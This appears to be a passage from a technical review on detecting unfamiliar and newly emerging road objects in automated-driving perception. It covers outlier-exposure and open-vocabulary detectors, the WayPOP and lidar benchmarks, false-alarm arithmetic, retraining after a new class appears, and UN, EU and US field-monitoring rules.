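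Nayal and colleagues then cut objects out of COCO images, pasted them into street scenes and trained the network to lower every known class's score on the pasted pixels. They adjusted only 0.21% of the network's parameters, and accuracy on known classes did not fall. Training with outliers also improves detection with the energy score. When Liu and colleagues used a large collection of web images as outliers, the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones fell from 33% to 3%.

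In a detector that returns boxes, a score can flag an unfamiliar object only if the detector has already drawn a box around it. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, therefore trained detectors to find unfamiliar objects as well as classify them. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used an image generator to add them to driving scenes. A second model checked that each object had appeared and corrected its box. The detectors then learned a single extra class covering all of these objects.

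On RoadObstacle, a test set with 557 real obstacles, a detector trained only on known classes put a box around 142, whatever label it assigned. VOS, an older method that learns to judge boxes but not to find more of them, found 16. The detector trained with painted outliers found 474 but also returned 471 false boxes. On RoadAnomaly, a set of web images, it found 419 of 731 objects and returned 1,222 false boxes.

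The outlier list shared 20 of its 90 object types with the test sets. Removing those 20 lowered one detector's average precision by at most 1.5 points. For another detector, removing them lowered precision by up to 3.6 points, but removing 20 unrelated types lowered it by up to 4.1. The variety of the outliers therefore seems to matter more than whether they include the test objects, which is encouraging for detecting objects that do not exist yet. However, both detectors started from models trained on large collections of everyday objects, which may have included the removed types.

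### Matching image regions to text

Open-vocabulary models avoid a fixed list of output classes by comparing images with text. CLIP and similar models convert both into vectors, with matching images and captions close together. To classify a region with vector v, the model compares it with the vector t_k of each phrase in a list, typically using the cosine similarity:

sim(v, t_k) = v·t_k / (‖v‖ ‖t_k‖)

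An engineer can add phrases such as "debris" or "road hazard" to catch objects with no class of their own. Another option is to list only the known classes and flag anything that matches none of them. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) does this with lidar. It trains a small additional network to align each object's lidar features with the text vector of a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian". While the vehicle is driving, the system multiplies the object's highest similarity to any sentence by the length of its feature vector, and flags the object if the result is too low. Because the sentences never change, the vehicle can store their vectors instead of running the language model.

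Kösel and colleagues used nine object types excluded from the nuScenes detection task as their unfamiliar objects. With one version of the lidar detector, ALOOD did better on average over all thresholds, but an older method that trains on artificially enlarged and shrunken objects made fewer errors at the usual 95% threshold. With the other version, ALOOD was clearly better. ALOOD needs no examples of unfamiliar objects, but like any scoring method, it can judge only objects that the detector has returned a box for.

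### WayPOP

*WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for outlining and tracking unknown objects, is the most varied recent driving test of both approaches. The researchers placed about 670 three-dimensional models from the public library Objaverse into 20 real Waymo driving sequences, then rendered each object for five cameras as the car drove past. This produced 980 tracks, each of which follows one object over time and from camera to camera. In one part of the benchmark, about half the objects are between 0.5 and 1.4 metres in their largest dimension.

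The main measure is panoptic quality (PQ), which runs from 0 to 100 and combines finding objects with outlining them:

PQ = (average overlap of the matched objects) × TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

TP is the number of objects found, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of objects missed. The table gives results for two sets of inserted objects. The first has everyday categories, such as guitars, cupboards and alligators. The second is less orderly and includes dragons, fantasy aircraft and four-legged robots. Open-set methods are built to flag objects outside their known classes.

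| Method | Type | Unknown PQ, everyday categories | Unknown PQ, second set | Known PQ, everyday categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoDS | Open-set | 34.6 | 31.1 | 45.1 |
| RbA | Open-set | 31.9 | 29.1 | 45.3 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Open-set | 27.5 | 26.1 | 46.9 |
| U3HS | Open-set | 9.3 | 13.2 | 32.8 |
| ODISE | Open-vocabulary | 30.9 | 23.6 | 24.1 |
| Four others | Open-vocabulary | 1.0 or less | Not reported | 10.8 to 27.5 |

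PoDS accurately outlined the objects it found, with an average overlap of 80%. Its score was low because the second factor was 43%. If it had as many false detections as misses, it found 43% of the objects.

Three of the four weakest open-vocabulary methods failed before they compared anything with text. They first decide whether a region is foreground, using a classifier trained on a fixed set of classes plus "void" for everything else. An inserted guitar tends to be classified as void, so the method discards the region before the phrase "debris" can match it. Ordinary detectors ignore unlabelled objects for much the same reason. The fourth, OpenWorldSAM, uses the phrases to search for regions, and generic phrases gave it too little information. ODISE avoided the problem because the version tested was trained on captions, which mention all kinds of objects.

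ODISE's result depends heavily on wording. Its unknown PQ was 7.7 with the single phrase "unknown object" and 30.9 with the full list of phrases, while its score on known classes hardly changed.

The comparison gives the open-set methods an advantage, because Mohan and colleagues trained them on Waymo images but used the open-vocabulary models as published. Fine-tuning would probably have raised the open-vocabulary models' scores, at least on known classes. The generic phrases were a reasonable choice, since nobody can list every object in advance, but a manufacturer could add specific names for hazards it knows about.

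Inserted objects may also be easier to spot than real ones. When the team made the lighting, occlusion and colours more realistic, RbA's unknown PQ fell from 38.0 to 29.9 and Mask2Anomaly's from 38.4 to 24.3. Both models had trained on pasted objects, so they may have partly learned to detect traces of pasting. The final images probably still contain some of these traces.

The inserted objects never move, so they include nothing like an e-scooter rider approaching the lane. They were still difficult to track. Even with perfect outlines in every image from the front camera, the tracker DEVA scored only 60 out of 100 for keeping each unknown object's identity. Its score rose to 68 when the researchers reconnected broken tracks using the fact that the objects were stationary.

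ODISE lost 7 points on the second set of objects, while PoDS and RbA lost about 3. Mohan and colleagues suggest that ODISE benefits when objects have recognisable category names. If so, a text-based method may do worse on a new type of vehicle, which has no established name when it first appears. But the two sets differ in other ways, including the spread of object sizes.

### Lidar results and a change of country

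Adding lidar to RbA raised its unknown PQ on *WayPOP* from 31.9 to 34.1. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain using lidar alone. Their method, NDP, learns from artificial obstacles made by raising irregular patches of the road surface in existing scans. On STU, a benchmark with real objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards on the road, it reached an average precision of 61.3 for individual lidar points, compared with 5.2 for the best earlier method tested.

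Most of those earlier methods were not trained with outliers, which explains some of the difference. On another lidar dataset, NDP scored 70.1 and a competitor trained with outliers scored 61.7. The choice of outliers also mattered. When the only outliers were unlabelled objects in the recordings, average precision on STU's validation data was 2.1, compared with 74.2 for the full method. Those objects were mainly rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps, and the network learned to recognise these instead of unfamiliar shapes in general.

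At a threshold that catches 95% of the points on unfamiliar objects, NDP also flags 3.3% of ordinary points, or 3,300 wrongly flagged points in a scan with 100,000 ordinary ones. Software then groups the flagged points into objects. At the object level, NDP's panoptic quality was only 25.0, though the best earlier result was 8.8.

A detector may also flag nearly everything when the vehicle moves to another region. Henriksson and colleagues tested three networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes mostly from German cities, on four datasets with the same 19 classes. They used the Mahalanobis distance to reject the most unusual pixels. Their illustrative safety requirement was to accept at least half of the pixels while keeping the remaining risk at or below 15%. They defined risk as 1 minus the overlap between predicted and correct regions.

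| Test data | Pixels accepted at 15% risk, best to worst network | Networks that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 99% to 98% | 3 of 3 |
| KITTI-360 validation (Karlsruhe) | 93% to 46% | 2 of 3 |
| A2D2 (southern Germany) | 43% to less than 1% | 0 of 3 |
| BDD100K (United States) | Less than 1% for all | 0 of 3 |

All three networks also passed on the larger KITTI-360 training set. On the American images, the best network could keep half its pixels only at a risk of 28.6%. No object there needed a new class, so differences in street scenes, cameras and labelling must have caused the failures. These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried 60 thresholds on each image, which a moving vehicle could not do. With one network, stricter thresholds sometimes increased the risk because they removed more correct pixels than wrong ones.

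### Rare and new objects raise the same alarm

An OOD score measures how an object compares with the training data, and none of the formulas use the date when the object first appeared. A score that perfectly followed the density of the training data would flag both an overturned truck and a delivery robot, because both are rare in the data.

Class imbalance also makes it harder to distinguish rare objects from new kinds of object. Suppose the training data contain 200 delivery vans for every ambulance, and the network is shown a vehicle that fits "ambulance" 200 times better than "van". The two factors cancel, so the network gives each class a probability of 50%. It has processed the evidence correctly, but its maximum softmax probability is lower than the 78% for the e-scooter rider, so any threshold that flags the rider will also flag the ambulance.

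The other scores have similar weaknesses. Five ambulances may supply thousands of training pixels for a Mahalanobis distance, but they vary so little that a sixth with different paint could get a large distance. For RbA, Nayal and colleagues tested whether each object query could recognise its class without the others. Most could, but performance dropped for rare classes such as trains, trucks and buses, so the queries behave least like independent yes-or-no classifiers for these.

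Methods for OOD detection with long-tailed training data are designed to correct for this. The most direct one adjusts the scores using each class's share of the training data, much as logit adjustment does for ordinary classification. When Li and colleagues tried such a correction on STU, average precision fell from 56.9 to 23.9. Another method, which weights rare and common classes differently during training with outliers, left average precision almost unchanged at 57.1. NDP, which learns typical patterns of logits for each class and uses them to rescale the energy score, raised average precision to 66.5.

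A fixed correction may fail because raising the scores of all rare classes also makes it easier to mistake an unfamiliar object for a known one. NDP improves average precision, but that metric is calculated over all points together, so it does not measure how often a rare class, such as bicycles, still triggers an alarm.

Teaching a detector an "unknown" class also makes it worse at detecting rare classes. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, average precision fell by 3.5 points for bicycles and 3.2 for trailers, but only 1.2 for cars. Some of the drop came from painting outliers over real objects, which removed training examples. Buses are also rare, but the team never painted over them, and they lost only 0.7 points.

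Engineers could test whether a detector confuses rare classes with unfamiliar ones by leaving a class, such as cyclists, out of training and comparing its scores with those of a rare class that stayed in, such as ambulances. If a randomly chosen cyclist scored as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen ambulance only half the time, the detector could not tell the two groups apart. But even a detector that always ranked them correctly would only have separated objects outside the label set from those inside it. A sofa and a new kind of delivery robot are both outside the label set, and telling which one is new requires information from beyond the image, such as when that kind of robot went on sale.

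The distinction matters mainly after the drive, when engineers use alarms to decide what data to collect.

### Predicting errors instead of novelty

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should reject an input when the network's answer is wrong, whether or not the input resembles the training data. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. A monitor that checks only for unfamiliarity can reject correct answers, which makes the system less available, and accept wrong answers about familiar inputs, which is dangerous.

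They tested this by using the known origin of each image to simulate a perfect novelty detector. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine kinds of unfamiliar data and ran two networks on all of them. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median case, because those errors were on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the images lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a detector that rejected every brightened image would have discarded four correct answers for each wrong one.

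These tests used small photographs, and a large share of them were unfamiliar. The argument is stronger on the road. Suppose 1 object in 10,000 is outside the label set and the network mislabels 1% of the others. Among 10,000 objects, the network would make about 100 errors on familiar objects and one on an unfamiliar object. A perfect novelty detector would catch only one of these roughly 101 errors.

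Later work has adopted this view. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, and notes that even the training data often contain examples the network gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. Guérin and colleagues also found a small practical benefit in leaving misclassified training images out when fitting one monitor, which raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision.

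An error monitor and a novelty detector should both flag an object outside the label set, because every label the network can give it is wrong. They differ on familiar classes, including rare ones. If the network correctly labels an overturned truck "truck", an error monitor would ideally accept the label, while a novelty detector would raise an alarm.

However, the correct label may have been luck, and a novelty alarm would have alerted engineers that their data contain few such trucks. Whether an answer counts as an error also depends on the annotations. If annotators label e-scooter riders as pedestrians, the output "pedestrian" counts as correct, and a monitor judged on those annotations should accept it. The vehicle would then keep predicting that the rider will move at walking speed.

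An error monitor must also be tested on examples of errors, and nobody has examples for a kind of vehicle that does not exist yet. The monitor is also specific to one version of the network, because a retrained network makes different mistakes. The case for predicting errors is convincing when the alarm is meant to change how the vehicle drives. The novelty score is still useful for deciding which recordings to keep, even when the network labelled the object correctly.

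### One real alarm in about 530

Suppose 1 object in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar objects but also wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. For a million objects, the counts would be as follows.

| | Objects | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about 1 in 530. A car that passes 1,000 objects an hour would have about 50 alarms an hour, with a real one only every 10 or 11 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%. Catching the remaining 5% of unfamiliar objects would barely change the proportion of real alarms.

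Rare objects from known classes could easily outnumber the unfamiliar ones among these alarms. If these rare objects make up 1% of all objects and half of them trigger an alarm, they account for 5,000 alarms per million objects, more than 50 times as many as the unfamiliar objects.

If the images were independent, requiring an alarm in three images in a row would cut the false alarm rate to 0.0125% (0.05³). The detector would catch 86% of unfamiliar objects (0.95³), and about 4 alarms in 10 would be real. But an ambulance that looks unusual in one image will probably look unusual in the next, so the actual gain would be smaller.

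The vehicle can also ignore objects that are far from its path. If 1 object in 100 is close enough to matter, alarms fall from 50 an hour to one every two hours. The proportion of real alarms stays at 1 in 530, unless unfamiliar objects are more likely than familiar ones to be in the road.

### What a vehicle can do with an alarm

A car's response to an unfamiliar object depends partly on whether a person can take over. In *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman explain that a Level 4 car, which drives without a human fallback, can carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre such as stopping at the roadside, while a Level 3 car can hand control back to a person. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a handover can be dangerous when the situation calls for a quick reaction. If a driver needs 5 seconds to take over at 30 m/s, the car travels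 150 m first, twice the 75 m it would need to stop.

They also warn that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. Whether to brake depends on how the harm from a collision compares with the harm from braking needlessly. If 1 alarm in 530 is real and braking then always prevents a collision, braking is worthwhile only if the collision would be at least 529 times as harmful as a needless stop. Slowing down gently meets this condition far more easily than an emergency stop with a lorry close behind.

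Even gentle slowing becomes a problem if it happens often. A car that slows from 14 to 7 m/s and speeds up again, at 2 m/s² each way, loses just under 2 seconds. With 50 alarms an hour, it loses about a minute and a half in total but brakes every 72 seconds on average, which passengers and drivers behind would soon find intolerable.

Engineers may respond to frequent false alarms by making the system slower to brake, as Uber did with its one-second delay, but this is also dangerous.

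It is often better for the car to find out more about the object before deciding what to do. The car can use lidar to check whether something solid is in the lane, whatever kind of object it is. This check also makes many false alarms harmless. An alarm about an oddly painted van changes little if the car was already going to keep its distance.

Ferreira and colleagues suggest another option, replacing an uncertain label with a broader one. If the network gives similar probabilities to "car" and "truck", the system can use "vehicle". For the e-scooter rider, "pedestrian" and "cyclist" together have a probability of about 96%, so the system could report a vulnerable road user and the planner could allow for a cyclist's speed. The car in the earlier example would then have slowed down in time without having to recognise an e-scooter.

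Henriksson and colleagues point out that the object is still there after its label is rejected, and they recommend that the vehicle proceed with caution. If the software deleted uncertain objects from its list, an alarm about the rider would leave the planner with less information than the wrong label "pedestrian" did.

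## Finding and learning new object types after release

An alarm can protect a car during one encounter, but the network will keep making the same mistake until engineers change it. The company has to notice the object, collect recordings of it, decide whether it needs its own class, correct the labels, retrain the network, compare the new version with the old one and install it. A rare object usually needs only more examples under an existing label, but a new type may need work at every step, and it becomes more common on the roads in the meantime.

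### From the first sightings to a new version

Cars can detect and record unfamiliar objects at the same time. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a system with two monitors. One checks whether the vehicle is behaving correctly, and the other checks for scenes unlike those used in development and testing. Whenever the system starts a safety measure, it also records data that developers can use to correct faults and extend their tests.

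If the network confidently labels an e-scooter rider "pedestrian" and neither monitor reacts, the car saves nothing. Engineers can therefore add other triggers for recording, such as a label that keeps changing, a speed that doesn't fit the label, or a lidar cluster where the camera network found no object. Random sampling can save objects that set off none of these triggers, but it is slow. If a fleet saves 200 random objects a day and the new type makes up 1 in 1,000 objects, the fleet will save one about every five days on average.

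The remaining steps take place at the company. Regulated safety systems do not keep learning in the field, according to a document on AI in cars summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer has to verify, validate and assess again before installing it under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which draws on the technical specification ISO/TS 5083:2025, also includes assessing the change's impact and updating the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough.

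The table compares the two repairs.

| Step | Overturned truck | E-scooter rider |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Search old recordings, stage or simulate the scene | Record encounters as the type spreads |
| Label set | No change | A new class, or a decision to use an existing one |
| Existing labels | Correct occasional mistakes | Find riders marked as pedestrians or left unmarked |
| Prediction | Usually no change | A new motion model for speed, turning and braking |
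| Planning | Usually no change | Rules for riders who switch between footpath and road |
| Testing | Add overturned trucks | Add riders and recheck every similar class |

### How a new type hides in the average

Drift detection compares the objects a fleet encounters now with those from a reference period. Before the network assigns a class to an object, it computes a list of numbers called a feature vector. Software can compare the distribution of one week's vectors with that of the reference vectors, for example by comparing the mean of each feature. The comparison needs no labels, so it can cover every object.

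Suppose a new type makes up a share ε of all objects and nothing else has changed. If P₀ is the old distribution and Q is the distribution of the new type's features, the current distribution is

P = (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ

and the mean of a feature moves by ε(μ_Q − μ₀). With ε at 1 in 1,000 and a feature on which the new type differs by 3 standard deviations, the mean moves by only 0.003 standard deviations. The random error in a mean of n independent objects is 1/√n standard deviations, so it takes a million objects to make the shift three times as large as the error.

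A fleet with two million encounters a day has that many by noon, but other changes can also move the feature. If winter coats move it by 0.05 standard deviations, their effect is about 17 times that of the new vehicle.

The choice of reference period matters when a new object type spreads slowly. If the type takes 100 weeks to reach 1 in 1,000 and the software compares each week with the one before, the weekly shift is 0.00003 standard deviations. Detecting it would take at least ten billion objects a week, but the fleet encounters only 14 million. With a fixed reference from the development cut-off, the shift builds up over time, but so do harmless changes in clothing and car design. Comparing each week with the same week in an earlier year removes some of the seasonal effect.

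Looking at smaller groups of objects usually works better. If a scooter company launches in a city that accounts for 2% of the fleet's encounters, its scooters might make up 1 in 1,000 encounters there but only 1 in 50,000 across the fleet. Engineers can also count the objects with unusual OOD scores. If 1% of familiar objects and all objects of the new type have such scores, the daily count rises from 20,000 to about 22,000, and the 2,000 additional objects should resemble one another enough for software to group them.

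This fails for riders whom the network can't distinguish from ordinary pedestrians, but their speed may still reveal them. Suppose 2 in 1,000 objects tracked as pedestrians used to move faster than 4 m/s, as runners do. If fast e-scooter riders come to make up another 2 in 1,000, the share moving faster than 4 m/s doubles, although the average tracked pedestrian looks much the same.

None of these methods can identify what has changed, so a person has to look at the recordings. The company may get its earliest warning of a new object type from the news rather than from its cars. For example, cities that license scooter schemes often announce them in advance.

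### A new class and old labels

Once engineers know about the object, they can give it its own class, add it to an existing one or leave it to class-agnostic detection. The choice depends mainly on whether the car should behave differently around it. An e-scooter rider moves faster than a pedestrian and seems to brake less reliably than a cyclist, which is a good reason for a separate class. An unusually painted delivery robot doesn't need its own class if the label set already includes delivery robots.

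A minimum number of examples is a poor criterion for naming a new object type, because the type would stay unnamed for as long as it was uncommon. Such a threshold is reasonable for a benchmark, though, as in nuScenes.

The company has presumably kept recording since the new type appeared. Annotators following the old instructions will have labelled e-scooter riders, for example, as pedestrians, and will have left objects unmarked if they resembled nothing in the label set. These labels contradict the new ones. Suppose the data include 1,000 riders labelled "e-scooterist" and 3,000 similar riders still labelled "pedestrian". If the network can't tell the two groups apart, its loss is lowest when it gives every rider a 25% probability of being an e-scooterist, so it will keep classifying them all as pedestrians, however long it trains.

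Engineers can find most of the outdated labels by training a first version of the model on the new examples and running it on the archive. People then check the objects labeled as pedestrians that the model classifies as riders. Unlabeled objects are harder to find because they have no box to review, and the model may miss the same partly hidden riders that annotators missed.

The prediction and planning software must also be able to handle the new class. If a company updated only the perception network, and the planning software treated any unfamiliar class as stationary, as Uber's did with "other", a correctly labelled rider could be in more danger than one labelled "pedestrian". The network and the software that uses its output therefore have to be updated together, which is seldom necessary for an unusual example of an existing class, such as the overturned truck.

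### Learning riders without forgetting pedestrians

The quickest way to add the class is to continue training the existing network on the new recordings alone. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets much worse at what it learned before. Training on each rider raises the "e-scooterist" score and lowers the "pedestrian" score, and the new data contains no pedestrians to raise the "pedestrian" score again.

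Suppose that, before the additional training, the network gives an ordinary pedestrian a logit of 9 for "pedestrian" and 5 for "e-scooterist". Considering only these two classes, the probability of "pedestrian" is 98%. If the training lowers the first logit by 3 and raises the second by 3, the network gives the same pedestrian an 88% probability of being an e-scooterist. Accuracy may fall less for classes that look less like riders, such as trucks, but it can still fall because they share the network's earlier layers.

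Incremental learning is the name for methods that add knowledge while limiting this loss. The simplest is replay, which mixes stored examples of the old classes into the new training data. Another method penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old classes:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old results depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A high λ protects the old classes but leaves less freedom to learn the new one.

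A third method, distillation, trains the new network to reproduce the old network's outputs. But the old network classifies riders, the new type, as pedestrians, so engineers have to leave riders out of the distillation. Otherwise, the new network will learn the error they are trying to correct.

A manufacturer that has kept its recordings can avoid most forgetting by retraining on old and new data together, though this takes more computation. Incremental methods are more useful to a company that needs a fix quickly or no longer has the old data, perhaps because of privacy rules. Joint training may still weaken detection of familiar objects, since detectors became somewhat worse at it when Ilyas and colleagues taught them an extra class for unfamiliar objects.

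### Checking that nothing got worse

An unchanged overall score is weak evidence that an update is safe. If the new version corrects 2% of the old version's outputs but introduces errors in another 2%, accuracy stays the same, even though the new errors may all involve people on crutches. Engineers should therefore run both versions on the same recordings and examine the objects that only the old version got right. Abrecht and colleagues recommend separate test sets for slices (parts) of the data, which help show whether the new errors are concentrated in one group of road users.

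Developers should also test for false alarms on the new class. Suppose there are 200 pedestrians for every e-scooter rider and the new network labels 0.5% of pedestrians "e-scooterist". That produces one false rider for each real one, so about half the riders reported to the planner would be pedestrians. The car would leave them more room than necessary, which is safer than mistaking a rider for a pedestrian, but it might also hesitate at every crossing.

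Before the new version controls any car, a company can run it in the background and compare its output with the current version's. This tests the new version in today's traffic, including anything that has appeared since the team built its test set.

### About 4,050 encounters before the fix

Suppose the fleet encounters a new type of object once on the first day, twice on the second, and so on. After T days, the total is about T²/2, so about 4,050 encounters occur before an update that ships on day 90. The expected number of collisions before the update is about 0.04 if one encounter in 100,000 leads to a collision, and about 4 if one in 1,000 does.

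Shipping on day 45 would halve the delay and cut total encounters by three quarters, to about 1,010, because the total grows with the square of the delay. For a rare object that the fleet meets at a steady rate, halving the delay only halves the encounters, so shipping quickly matters more for a type that is spreading.

The same growth limits how fast engineers can collect examples. If they need 1,000 encounters and the cars save every one, they have enough on about day 45, which leaves 45 days for labelling, training and testing before an update on day 90. If the cars detect and save only one encounter in ten, collection alone takes until day 141, too late for that update. Better detection in the car can therefore shorten the wait for an update even when it doesn't improve the car's driving.

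Outside review also takes time. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, warned in its comments on a proposed UN regulation that extensive documentation could slow down manufacturers that update their systems continuously. In the example, a 30-day delay from day 90 to day 120 would add 3,150 encounters. The delay matters, but a faulty update could affect how the car responds to every pedestrian and cyclist, who far outnumber e-scooter riders. A sensible compromise would be a quick review for small changes and a thorough one for new classes.

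### What a company can do in the meantime

Some protective measures do not require a new network. The company can limit the ODD by keeping its cars out of areas where the new type is common, much as Waymo used map changes and weather controls after a car drove into flood water. If 80% of encounters happen in one district and the cars stop driving there on day 30, the total before the fix falls from 4,050 to about 1,170. This works well for scooters concentrated around a city centre but poorly for a vehicle that people ride everywhere.

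Lower speeds help wherever the object is. With half a second to react and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 23 m to stop from 50 km/h and 10 m from 30 km/h. Engineers may also be able to change the prediction software first, for instance so that it assumes any "pedestrian" measured at more than 3 m/s will keep moving at that speed. In the earlier example of a rider approaching the road, this rule would have let the car brake in time once it had a reliable speed measurement. Such a change needs testing but no new training data.

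Remote help is useful mainly when the car has already stopped or slowed down. *Connected Dependability Cage* passes problems that the vehicle cannot resolve to a human operator, who can take control remotely or send someone to the scene. An operator could guide a car around an unfamiliar machine blocking the lane. But the operator can do little about a rider who will cross in three seconds, and receives no request if the network has confidently mislabeled the rider.

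### Field monitoring in the standards

ISO 21448 is the safety standard that comes closest to separating rare objects from new ones. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 13 requires monitoring in the field to check the manufacturer's estimate of the risk from unknown scenarios and to identify new risks as the context evolves. If overturned trucks turn up more often than expected, the estimate was wrong, whereas the arrival of e-scooters changes the context, and the estimate may have been sound when engineers made it.

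Two other standards support the same kind of monitoring without making that distinction central. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, specifically covers AI in road vehicles and extends a network's safety argument to cover its time in use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, relies on a safety case supported by safety performance indicators, which measure whether the case's claims still hold. A manufacturer could make "the network has a suitable class for nearly all road users it meets" one of those claims. It would then need people to regularly label a sample of road users, because the network's own list of classes cannot reveal a missing class.

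Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, explain how fleet data can keep a risk estimate current. They multiply each scenario's frequency by the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then add up the results across scenarios. Frequencies measured from cars on the road would raise the estimate as a new type of vehicle spreads, if somebody had defined a scenario for it. They also want monitoring to detect unknown scenarios as traffic changes, and they mention new mobility devices. The method is still being developed in CERTAIN, a European project that runs until 2028.

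### UN, EU and US rules in late 2026

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system throughout the product's life, and must continuously monitor and report performance after deployment. According to the official minutes on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits new object types, because nobody could have written tests for them in advance.

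The binding version, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the parties to the agreement have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

Manufacturers will have to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences under a draft UN regulation, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft's reporting thresholds, which include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow, were too broad. They may be too narrow for new object types, because a network could label thousands of e-scooter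 riders as pedestrians without crossing either threshold. The manufacturer might then not report the problem until someone is injured.

The rules also leave manufacturers some freedom in how they respond. Under guidance proposed by the European Commission and listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a manufacturer would analyse every occurrence but would not have to take corrective action each time. It would decide based on the consequences of the occurrence and the impact of a change. This is reasonable for an isolated oddity, but a new type of object can look like one for its first few weeks. A good analysis would therefore cover whether encounters are increasing as well as how much harm they have caused so far. The UN forum is due to consider the finished guidance in March 2027.

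None of these rules appears to treat new object types separately from rare ones, except indirectly by referring to what is "reasonably foreseeable". An overturned truck is clearly foreseeable, but a vehicle that nobody has invented is not. Once a new vehicle such as the e-scooter is on the streets, it becomes foreseeable for every car still in use, including those approved earlier. More specific rules may follow, since GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has listed unknown scenarios and retraining among the topics for systems that learn to drive end to end. The final drafts of the next amendments are not due until January 2029.

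The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to document that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios during its lifetime, and to have a safety management system. An amendment that took effect in March 2026 removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer can have approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Larger fleets will meet more unfamiliar objects, but they also give manufacturers more data for detecting them.

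In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA has no power to approve an automated driving system before release. The UN adopted a parallel global technical regulation under an agreement that includes the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to begin incorporating such a regulation into its own rules, but can decline if it gives written reasons.

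Field monitoring in the United States currently relies mainly on crash reports, other defect reports and recalls. The Alliance supported adopting the UN text but asked NHTSA not to make companies report the same information twice. If NHTSA kept its existing crash form unchanged, the form would still have no field for whether the network had a class for the object. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists 31 July 2027 as the scheduled end of the comment period.

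### Cars that never get the update

A robotaxi company owns its cars and can update them within weeks. Privately owned cars often stay on the road for more than ten years, and manufacturers rarely or never replace the networks in many of their driver-assistance systems. Some cars need a workshop visit to be updated, and others lack the computing power for a newer network.

Even a small share of cars that never receive the update can account for most of the exposure. Suppose the fleet's daily number of encounters continues to grow by one each day for three years, and a tenth of the cars are never updated. Those cars have about 60,000 encounters in that time, nearly 15 times as many as the whole fleet had before day 90.

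A human driver reduces the danger, because an attentive driver can still brake when an emergency braking system does not recognise an e-scooter rider. But drivers who rely on the system may react late, and they cannot know that it recognises cyclists more reliably than types of vehicle introduced after it was built.

The rules for these systems are more limited. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which help to steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It has a section on monitoring them in operation, but it took effect in September 2024, long after many of the cars now on the road were approved. The EU applies it only to vehicles fitted with such a system, according to EUR-Lex. A manufacturer may learn from monitoring that its older cars misjudge a new kind of vehicle, but monitoring doesn't give those cars the means to run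 a better network.

For a car that will probably never be updated, engineers have to do most of the preparation for new object types before release. Broad classes such as "vulnerable road user" stay useful longer than narrow ones, and predictions based on measured speed work even for types of vehicle that do not exist yet. A lidar or radar check for solid obstacles still works when the label set is out of date, though many cheaper cars have no lidar. If a new type becomes common and the older system handles it dangerously, the manufacturer may have to restrict the function or switch it off, which also removes its protection against the cars and pedestrians it does recognise.
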